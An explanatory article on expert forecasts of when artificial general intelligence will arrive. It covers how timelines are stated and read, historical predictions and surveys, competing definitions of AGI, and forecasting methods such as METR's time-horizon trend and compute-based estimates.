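# Expert forecasts of AGI timelines: how they are formed, elicited and checked

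## What an AGI timeline is and who makes one

An AGI timeline is a belief about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, will arrive. Forecasters set the threshold for AGI in different places, so a date means little without knowing which threshold it refers to. AI researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and investors all produce timelines, and governments, funders and firms plan around them.

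Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. In February 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, gave even odds of AGI by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Thousands of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares that figure with company leaders' talk of AGI within one to four years. The forecasts differ partly because people define AGI differently, partly because they disagree about AI itself, and partly because they interpret the numbers differently.

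### How to read a timeline

Nobody can know the year, so a properly stated timeline gives a probability for each date. Take an invented forecaster, Ruth, who writes hers down in December 2026. She gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2035, and she thinks there is a 15% chance that it never arrives. That leaves 35% for the years after 2035. Year by year, her belief might look like this:

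| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 6% | 10% |
| 2029 | 7% | 17% |
| 2030 | 8% | 25% |
| 2031 | 7% | 32% |
| 2032 | 6% | 38% |
| 2033 | 5% | 43% |
| 2034 | 4% | 47% |
| 2035 | 3% | 50% |
| After 2035 | 35% | 85% |
| Never | 15% | |

Ruth's median is 2035, the year her running total of probability reaches one half. She gives that year itself only a 3% chance, though a headline would probably read "expert predicts AGI in 2035". Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2030, but she gives only a 25% chance that AGI will exist by the end of that year. The mode falls well before the median because her distribution is lopsided, with no probability before the present and a long tail of late dates.

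Ruth's median depends on how an analyst treats the 15% she gives to "never". If the analyst drops it and asks only when AGI arrives if it arrives at all, her median becomes the date when her total passes 42.5%, half of the remaining 85%. That happens during 2033, two years earlier than her original median, even though she has not changed her mind. Her full forecast has no average date, because "never" can't be averaged with years.

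Many published timelines are also conditional on an assumption, such as "if nothing slows progress down". Say Ruth sees a 30% chance of a serious slowdown before 2035, from a war, a ban or a collapse in funding. She gives AGI by 2035 a 15% chance with a slowdown and 65% without one, which makes 50% overall (0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 15%). Her median conditional on no slowdown is therefore some way before 2035, and anyone who quotes it as her unconditional forecast gives an earlier date than she actually expects.

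News reports sometimes confuse a forecast's mode, the single most likely year, with its median. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story of runaway AI progress set mainly in 2027. Kokotajlo's median for the runaway had slipped to 2028 while they worked on it, but they kept 2027, partly because it was still his modal year, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. When the group later released a new forecasting model, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians and reported a delay. The group did expect a later date than before, but this comparison overstated the change. It published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in which it conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

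### Who makes timelines

Leaders of AI companies see the next generation of systems before anyone else. They also need to raise money. 80,000 Hours judges that they were too optimistic in the past, but more accurate than most about recent progress.

AI researchers understand the technology, but a specialist in one kind of algorithm may not be especially good at judging how fast the whole field will advance. In a large 2022 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

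Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They are practiced at working with probabilities but usually know less about AI than AI experts do.

Modelling groups calculate a date from measured trends, such as the growth of computing power, and from assumptions about what AGI requires. Some revise their figures several times a year. For example, *AI 2027*'s forecasters reported slightly shorter timelines in their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

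Traders put money on their view of when AGI will arrive, either in a prediction market or by buying assets whose value depends on AI. A bet on a distant event ties up the stake until the bet is settled, which discourages such bets.

No group consistently forecasts the earliest dates. In 2022, before ChatGPT, a panel of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s, and AI researchers asked a year later gave much earlier dates. By spring 2026, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts on at least one narrower question, which was when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

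### Early predictions

People have forecast human-level AI for about as long as the field has existed. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of AI's founders, made the most quoted early forecast when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the line to 1965, when Simon published *The shape of automation for men and management*, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to a 1960 essay.

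Simon's prediction is less extreme in context, because he went on to argue that people would keep the jobs at which machines had the smallest advantage, such as work on rough ground or flexible problem-solving. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the essay's account of the division of labour has held up remarkably well. But the technical claim plainly failed, whether the deadline is taken as 1980 or 1985, because machines could still do only a small part of human work.

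I. J. Good, a British mathematician, came closer to the modern form. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until about 1972 to 1989. This assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years, so the centre of his forecast had moved 15 years later in the 11 years since his first guess.

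Retellings tend to make the whole period sound this optimistic. Muehlhauser, who checked the original sources, agrees that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but finds that later accounts exaggerate much of it. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying so. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

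The first known poll supports the more cautious picture. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Michie warned that such predictions lacked an objective basis. The respondents seem to have given no confidence levels, so the poll shows how much they disagreed but not how unsure each of them was.

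In 2015, Grace's *Michie and overoptimism* pointed out that only just over a quarter of the forecasts in Michie's 1972 survey had been proved wrong. The respondents who predicted fifty years joined that group in 2022, bringing the share who were too optimistic to roughly three in five. The rest may yet prove too cautious or about right.

### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Almost no one ran polls on the question for three decades after that, and a few small ones followed in the 2000s. In 2012 and 2013, two Oxford philosophers ran the survey that later work usually takes as its starting point, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They wrote to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 answers.

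They avoided the term "artificial general intelligence", which they thought would associate the survey with one camp, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI): a machine able to do most of the jobs people do, and to do them "at least as well as a typical human". Later surveys use the same initials for a much higher bar, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so all the dates are conditional forecasts. Each person named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, or ticked "never". The medians came out as follows:

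| Group | Answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 would have been later if the sample had included fewer people from AGI conferences. They supplied 42% of the answers and already believed that the field should aim for general intelligence. The other three groups put a 50% chance at 2048 or 2050.

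Müller and Bostrom also left "never" answers out of their averages, which makes the dates earlier. Seven people chose "never" for the 50% question and 28, about one in six, chose it for the 90% question. The mean for the 50% question was still as late as 2081, however, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers can raise a mean considerably, which is one reason forecasters prefer medians.

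Some of the people who declined thought the question was absurd. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known early critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for an answer to check whether sceptics had been less likely to take part, but only three answered, too few to tell. They said their aim was to gauge perceptions and that nobody should treat the results as well-founded predictions.

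From 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked similar questions of a far larger group, made up of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Under its stricter definition of HLMI, the median forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the same panel of experts, so it can track how each person's forecasts change.

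### Evidence or shared belief

Why the dates moved, and whether the nearest of them deserve trust, is the central dispute about AGI timelines.

On one view, near-term forecasts follow from evidence. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, crowd forecasts and models of computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates, although they work in different ways. Forecasters also have something to measure now, which they did not in Simon's day. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and the length of software task that AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. People who hold this view add that when researchers have been wrong recently, as with the Python question, they have mostly expected progress to be slower than it was.

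The opposing view is that many people hold short timelines because others in their circles do, so a hundred matching forecasts may reflect only a few separate judgements. Muehlhauser examined 65 earlier published forecasts and found that about 70% came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, or a single interview series. Metaculus, too, seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. Heavy spending by AI companies may not be independent support for short timelines. Sarma and colleagues point out that the biggest spenders often make the boldest claims, so the spending and the claims can reinforce each other.

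Neither side can settle the dispute by pointing to the other's social circle. People may join a circle because its evidence persuaded them, and sceptics have circles of their own. The 2023 jump in forecasts shows how hard it is to separate the effect of evidence from that of social influence. Thousands of conference authors are not a clique, but they had all just watched the same product launch.

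Making or judging a forecast well starts with defining the event and then estimating its date. Using other people's judgement also involves choosing experts, wording the questions, combining the answers and testing whether the experts' agreement is independent evidence. Someone then has to score old forecasts against what happened and decide whether the event has occurred. That decision is harder now that AI systems make discoveries of their own. Two further questions are what market prices imply about AGI and what funders and companies do with the dates they are given.

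## Defining the event to be dated

On one day in autumn 2025, the Metaculus crowd's estimates for two definitions of general AI were more than five years apart. The estimate was October 2027 for "weakly general" AI, the subject of Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and June 2033 for "general" AI, which must also be able to work through a robot. The second definition is harder to meet, so its date should be later.

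Forecasts of related milestones can be checked against each other. If milestone A cannot happen without milestone B, then B must be at least as likely as A by every date, so B's median date can't be later than A's. AI researchers' answers have broken this rule by decades, so readers need to compare definitions before comparing dates.

### What the main definitions cover

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The company does not specify what "most" means, whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones, how much the systems may cost, or whether physical work counts. Suppose that non-physical work accounts for 60% of all wages, and that an AI system outperforms people at 70% of that work. The system then covers 42% of all wages, so it qualifies as AGI only if physical work doesn't count. In *Our principles*, Altman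 (2026) restated OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but did not define the term.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines the two stricter milestones used in the AI Impacts surveys. HLMI, in its stricter sense, is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when someone could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both include physical work. Respondents were told to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They were also told to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so either milestone could be reached while firms still employed people in every trade.

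The Forecasting Research Institute excluded physical work from the definition of AGI it gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in spring 2026. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as human labour. The human benchmark is performance in 2025, so it won't rise as workers get better AI tools. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agree that it has. A footnote in the institute's post instead gives the standard as "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is considerably harder to meet because one professional in ten is above the 90th percentile.

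Metaculus uses a set of tests instead. They appear in full in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on a play-money prediction market. A single system must do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to tell it from a person;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, with suitable robot hardware and written instructions;
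- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* can resolve through a public demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. None of its tests requires the system to do a job. In early December 2026 the estimate was April 2030, about three years earlier than the February estimate.

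The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts several steps instead of a single threshold. One step in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder, which means full automation of coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on two more. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The post also describes TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work, which may be an easier standard, since much white-collar work doesn't require a top expert.

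| Milestone | Physical work | Human standard | Cost limit | Feasible or deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not stated | "Humans" | None | Systems must exist |
| HLMI | Included | Human workers, every task | Cheaper than people | Feasible |
| FAOL | Included | Human workers, every occupation | Cheaper than people | Feasible |
| LEAP, 2026 | Excluded | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human cost | On sale |
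| Metaculus general AI | One assembly test | Test scores, and passing as a person | None | Demonstrated or announced |
| Automated Coder | Excluded | Replaces human coders | None stated | System must exist |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Excluded | World's best researchers, without AI | Good enough value for a company to prefer it | Use inside one company is enough |
| TED-AI | Excluded, if it means white-collar work | Top experts | None stated | System must exist |

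A difference in one cell of this table can change the date by years. For example, a system that does a $50-an-hour job well but costs $250 an hour to run is already within LEAP's cost limit. To meet the HLMI definition, it would have to cost less than $50 an hour, which would take another 2.3 years if running costs halved every year.

In the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) warns against directly comparing dates from groups that measure different things. The warning is fair, but definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. In November 2026, Lifland and his co-authors put the chance of TED-AI, a system that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Such a system would also beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, and so meet LEAP's standard of ability. Yet LEAP's median expert expected AGI around 2050.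 LEAP's conditions on price, commercial release and panel agreement might add a few years, and its panel answered six months earlier, but most of the gap looks like a real disagreement about AI.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave very different dates for two similar events. They gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. But if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. If anything, FAOL should come first, because it requires only that someone could build the machines. The gap was larger in earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

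No respondent had to contradict themselves to produce this result, since 1,714 participants answered about HLMI and 774 others answered about FAOL (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). But AI Impacts divided them at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They suggest several possibilities, and a follow-up survey could tell them apart.

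One possible explanation for the different dates is that respondents have the same event in mind for both questions but are influenced by the wording. "Task" may suggest small, separate pieces of work like those AI already does, while "occupation" suggests a whole career. If so, people who see both questions side by side should notice the conflict and give dates that are closer together.

Respondents may instead believe that a job involves more than its individual tasks. A shop manager, for example, has to notice what needs doing, switch between duties and answer for the result. If they believe this, the gap should remain in a side-by-side comparison and be wider for jobs with many interlocking parts than for narrower jobs, such as driving a truck.

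The HLMI question also differed in assuming that science continues "without major negative disruption". This is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which suggests roughly 30% by 2037, but they gave FAOL only 10% by 2037. For the risk of disruption alone to explain that difference, they would have to see about a two-in-three chance of a major disruption to science within 14 years. Adding the assumption to the FAOL question should close the gap if it is the cause.

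The order of the questions seems a more likely explanation. Before dating FAOL, respondents forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable. They then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, and dated that too. These questions draw attention to the hardest cases, which respondents to the HLMI question never had to consider. If order matters, respondents should give earlier dates for FAOL when that question comes first, and later dates for HLMI when they begin by naming the hardest task they can think of.

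The 2116 figure is itself also shaky. About half the respondents gave probabilities for set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers. The 2116 date is 93 years ahead, far beyond the last of those points, so it depends partly on the shape of the curve.

Whatever the cause, anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date for AGI is quoting the answer to only one of the two wordings. The difference between the wordings is about five times as large as the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. The direction of that shift depends less on the wording, because the FAOL date also moved earlier, by 48 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later reanalysis by AI Impacts, combines the task (HLMI) and occupation (FAOL) answers. That makes sense if both groups were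 dating the same event, but if they had different events in mind, the combined date isn't a forecast of either one.

### Scoring cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI without referring to jobs, as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It uses psychologists' models of human intelligence to divide this ability into ten domains, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and long-term memory storage, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 was especially weak at storing long-term memories.

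The score leaves out physical abilities and specialised professional know-how. In a passage on the prediction-market page *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, Hendrycks and his colleagues describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and say the score does not directly predict automation.

To turn the score into an event, a forecaster also needs a cut-off. The prediction-market page requires a score above 95%. The cut-off matters because strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A system that stored no new memories could still score 90%, even though it would forget each day's work. To score above 95%, a system would have to earn more than half the points in every domain.

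### Whether to use the term at all

Some researchers would rather abandon AGI as a goal than keep refining the definition. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The most relevant to forecasting is the "illusion of consensus", in which people appear to share a goal because they use the same word. Another is "generality debt", which means putting off decisions about what a general system should be able to do. They also object to presenting AGI as a value-neutral goal. They want the field to pursue a variety of specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

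Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests or ideology of the people who offer them, and that promises of AGI help to justify public spending and limits on regulation. One of their examples is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. A narrow product could meet that test if it were profitable enough.

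These arguments are stronger against pursuing AGI than against forecasting it. A government might think AGI a bad goal and still need to know when someone else could build it. Forecasters can also avoid vagueness by stating a threshold, as LEAP's organisers did. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* agrees with the critics that businesses lower the standard for AGI to justify early dates, but it keeps the term and defines it strictly, as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The AI Futures Project's milestones partly address the criticism, because a forecast of full coding automation doesn't need the word AGI. The illusion of consensus is harder to fix, since people can easily repeat a date without its definition.

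### One model under each definition

A hypothetical model in December 2026 proves theorems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades and writes excellent software, but it has no skill with robots and does badly at some ordinary office jobs. As a bookkeeper, for example, it loses track of a client's affairs after a few weeks. Such unevenness is realistic. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) calls leading models' abilities "spiky", though he expects many of today's weaknesses to disappear.

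| Definition | Has the model reached it? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Whether physical work counts, and how to measure "most" |
| HLMI | No | It fails at some tasks, and no other machine fills every gap |
| FAOL | Almost certainly not | Whether anyone could build machines for the remaining jobs |
| LEAP, 2026 | No | Bookkeeping is a non-physical occupation |
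| Metaculus general AI | No | It can't assemble the model car |
| Automated Coder | Perhaps | Whether it can do all the coding without people |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Perhaps | Whether it is also good at choosing experiments |
| TED-AI | No | It is worse than experts at some office work |
| Hendrycks score above 95% | Probably not | Its memory; mathematics earns ten points at most |
| $100 billion profit | Unclear | Sales |

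The model's theorems would impress almost anyone, but they do little to help it meet these definitions. Mathematics is one occupation among many for LEAP and isn't among Metaculus's headline requirements. The model's poor bookkeeping rules it out under LEAP but is irrelevant to whether it counts as an Automated Coder. If engineers gave the model a capable robot, it could conceivably pass all the Metaculus tests without getting better at bookkeeping.

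The definitions also differ on whether one system has to do everything. HLMI and FAOL refer to machines in the plural, so a separate bookkeeping program could make up for the model's weakness. LEAP and Metaculus require a single system. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree about everything this model can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

### Repairing "AGI 2027"

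The last of the nine forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Benaich, an AI investor, publishes the report every autumn and grades the previous year's predictions in it. Under its grading rules (State of AI Report, 2026), each prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". Most of the other eight come close, such as the prediction that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases by AI agents. "AGI 2027" comes with no definition of AGI, and Lee reports that the only reason given for the forecast is the speed of AI progress.

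The 2025 report predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents' checkouts, and that spending on advertising for AI agents would reach $5 billion. These thresholds let the graders record a miss, because although AI agents did buy things in the following year, they found no evidence that either figure had been reached. They could not grade "AGI 2027" this way, because it sets no threshold. Its deadline is also loose. The 2026 report came out in October, and the next edition will grade its predictions. If that edition also appears in October, a system released in November 2027 would fit the wording but arrive after the grading.

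Lee concedes that leaving AGI undefined could be the honest choice, since the definition largely determines the answer. That is a good reason to fix the definition before anyone knows the outcome. A version that graders could use would give a probability, which the original lacks, that by 31 December 2027 at least one AI system will meet all of these conditions.

1. Any US business can buy access to it.
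2. An assessor with no stake in an AI company or in the forecast draws 50 mainly non-physical occupations at random, giving larger occupations a higher chance. The assessor picks 20 typical tasks from each, at least two of which take a month.
3. The system gets the same instructions, files and software as a new employee, and no other human help.
4. Experienced people in each occupation mark its work alongside that of average professionals, without knowing which is which. The system passes an occupation if its average mark is no more than a tenth below theirs, and it must pass at least 45 of the 50.
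5. The total cost, including failed attempts, is no higher than the professionals' pay for the same work.
6. The assessor publishes the result by 30 June 2028. If nobody runs the test, the forecast stays ungraded.

The fourth condition includes a margin because, without one, a system exactly as good as the professionals would fail in about half the occupations by chance.

Other thresholds would be just as defensible. Replacing average professionals with 90th-percentile ones would bring the test close to LEAP's standard, and including physical jobs would bring it closer to HLMI. Under the version above, the imagined model could pass if its trouble with long-running work made it fall short in only a few of the 50 occupations, but it would fail if that number reached six.

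The test would also be expensive. Fifty occupations with 20 tasks each make 1,000 tasks, and professionals would have to do them all too. Benaich could save most of that money by naming a panel in advance and accepting its majority vote, but the result would then depend on the panel's opinion of the system.

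## How a forecaster arrives at a date

Even with a precise definition of AGI, a forecaster needs a way to estimate when it will arrive. Some forecasters start from base rates, assuming that AGI resembles earlier inventions. Others extend a measured trend, assuming that it will continue and that they know which point on it corresponds to AGI. More elaborate models estimate how much computing power and research AGI requires, and when developers will have enough of both. Many people use the latest systems and judge from their impression of what the systems still lack. Most published dates combine several of these methods, and even the most mathematical forecasts depend on some guessed numbers.

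### Base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. AGI has never happened, so the forecaster has only failures to count. The simplest tool is a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that success has the same unknown chance every year and that, before any evidence, every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* years without success, the probability of success within the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

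Suppose the count starts in 1956, when AI researchers held their founding workshop. By the end of 2026 they have gone 70 years without AGI, so the rule gives a 12% chance of AGI in the next ten years and a median of 2097. If the count starts in 2012, when neural networks began to dominate the field, the chance rises to 40% and the median falls to 2041. The rule provides no way to choose between these start years, and it ignores how capable today's systems are. It gives a first estimate for someone who knows nothing else about AI.

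The history of other technologies is more useful as a check on trends. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives some weight to extrapolating AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. In December 2025, this method gave a date of about the end of 2031. But the project concedes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. It also uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far, so a trend that began in 2019 deserves some trust until the early 2030s and very little in the 2050s.

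### METR's time horizon

The trend that matters most to current forecasts comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed rating a model by how long the tasks it can do take a skilled person.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because the model has to be more reliable.

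A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though AI agents usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon is expected to succeed at about half of such tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

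The original paper found a doubling time of seven months since 2019, but growth has been faster recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

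To estimate a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between the present horizon of 27 hours and a target, then multiplies by the doubling time. A work-month of 167 hours is 6.2 times the present horizon, or 2.6 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the present horizon, or 6.2 doublings away.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if each takes 3.6 months | Wait if each takes 7 months |
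|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

Counting from November 2026, AI would reach a work-year in autumn 2028 at the recent pace and in summer 2030 at the older one.

Errors in the starting horizon matter less than errors in the doubling time. If the true horizon were half as long as estimated, every forecast date would be one doubling time later. The horizon estimates are uncertain. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 longest tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* and estimated the rest. The blogger ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the dates by about four months at the recent pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every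 version of the analysis. However, the analysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time too.

The main uncertainty is therefore which pace will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Companies had expanded this training very quickly, and the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once the training used a sizable share of their computing power. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no return to the seven-month pace so far.

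Even people who follow the trend closely have trouble predicting its next few points. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The next month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and raised it to more than 100 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is closer to her first guess, although the new tasks are harder than the ones she had in mind.

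### Why a work-year of software is not AGI

An AI with a one-year horizon would still fail half of the year-long tasks, and those tasks would nearly all involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found exponential growth in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If bookkeeping, say, had a horizon one-hundredth as long as software's, it would be 6.6 doublings behind. That is two years at the recent pace and almost four at the older one, assuming that bookkeeping improves as fast as software.

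METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and an automatic way to check the result, and they require no knowledge of a firm's history. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the project might do the same work much faster. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

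The November update included some work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performed in their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so the conversion may account for some of the difference. A constant 33-fold gap would delay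 a milestone by five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. If the gap is growing, as Naam argues, the delay would be longer.

A work-year may also be more than AGI requires. Cotra points out that few tasks take a year in the way that fixing one bug takes an hour, because most big software projects consist of smaller pieces that different people can do in parallel. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces, a team of them might manage a project of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. She doubts that this would fully work, since breaking up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, it is unclear what a horizon longer than a few weeks adds.

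### Computing power and the brain

Forecasters based their dates on trends in computer hardware before anyone could chart what AI systems could do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, and predicted human-level AI for 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given even odds of it by 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record compared with what other people expected at the time. That judgment depends on AGI arriving fairly soon, though, and Moravec's first prediction has already proved wrong.

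A computer as fast as a brain is of little use until someone trains it, so in her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. She also counted better algorithms as extra computing power, so a method that trains an equally good model with half the computation counts as a doubling. Forecasters call this combined measure of hardware and algorithms effective compute.

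The date then depends on how far effective compute has to rise and how fast it grows. If it grows tenfold a year, a requirement 1,000 times today's level is three years away and a requirement a million times today's level is six. So a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's compute shifts the date by only three years. With threefold growth, the same error shifts it by more than six. Cotra's median was 2050 for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

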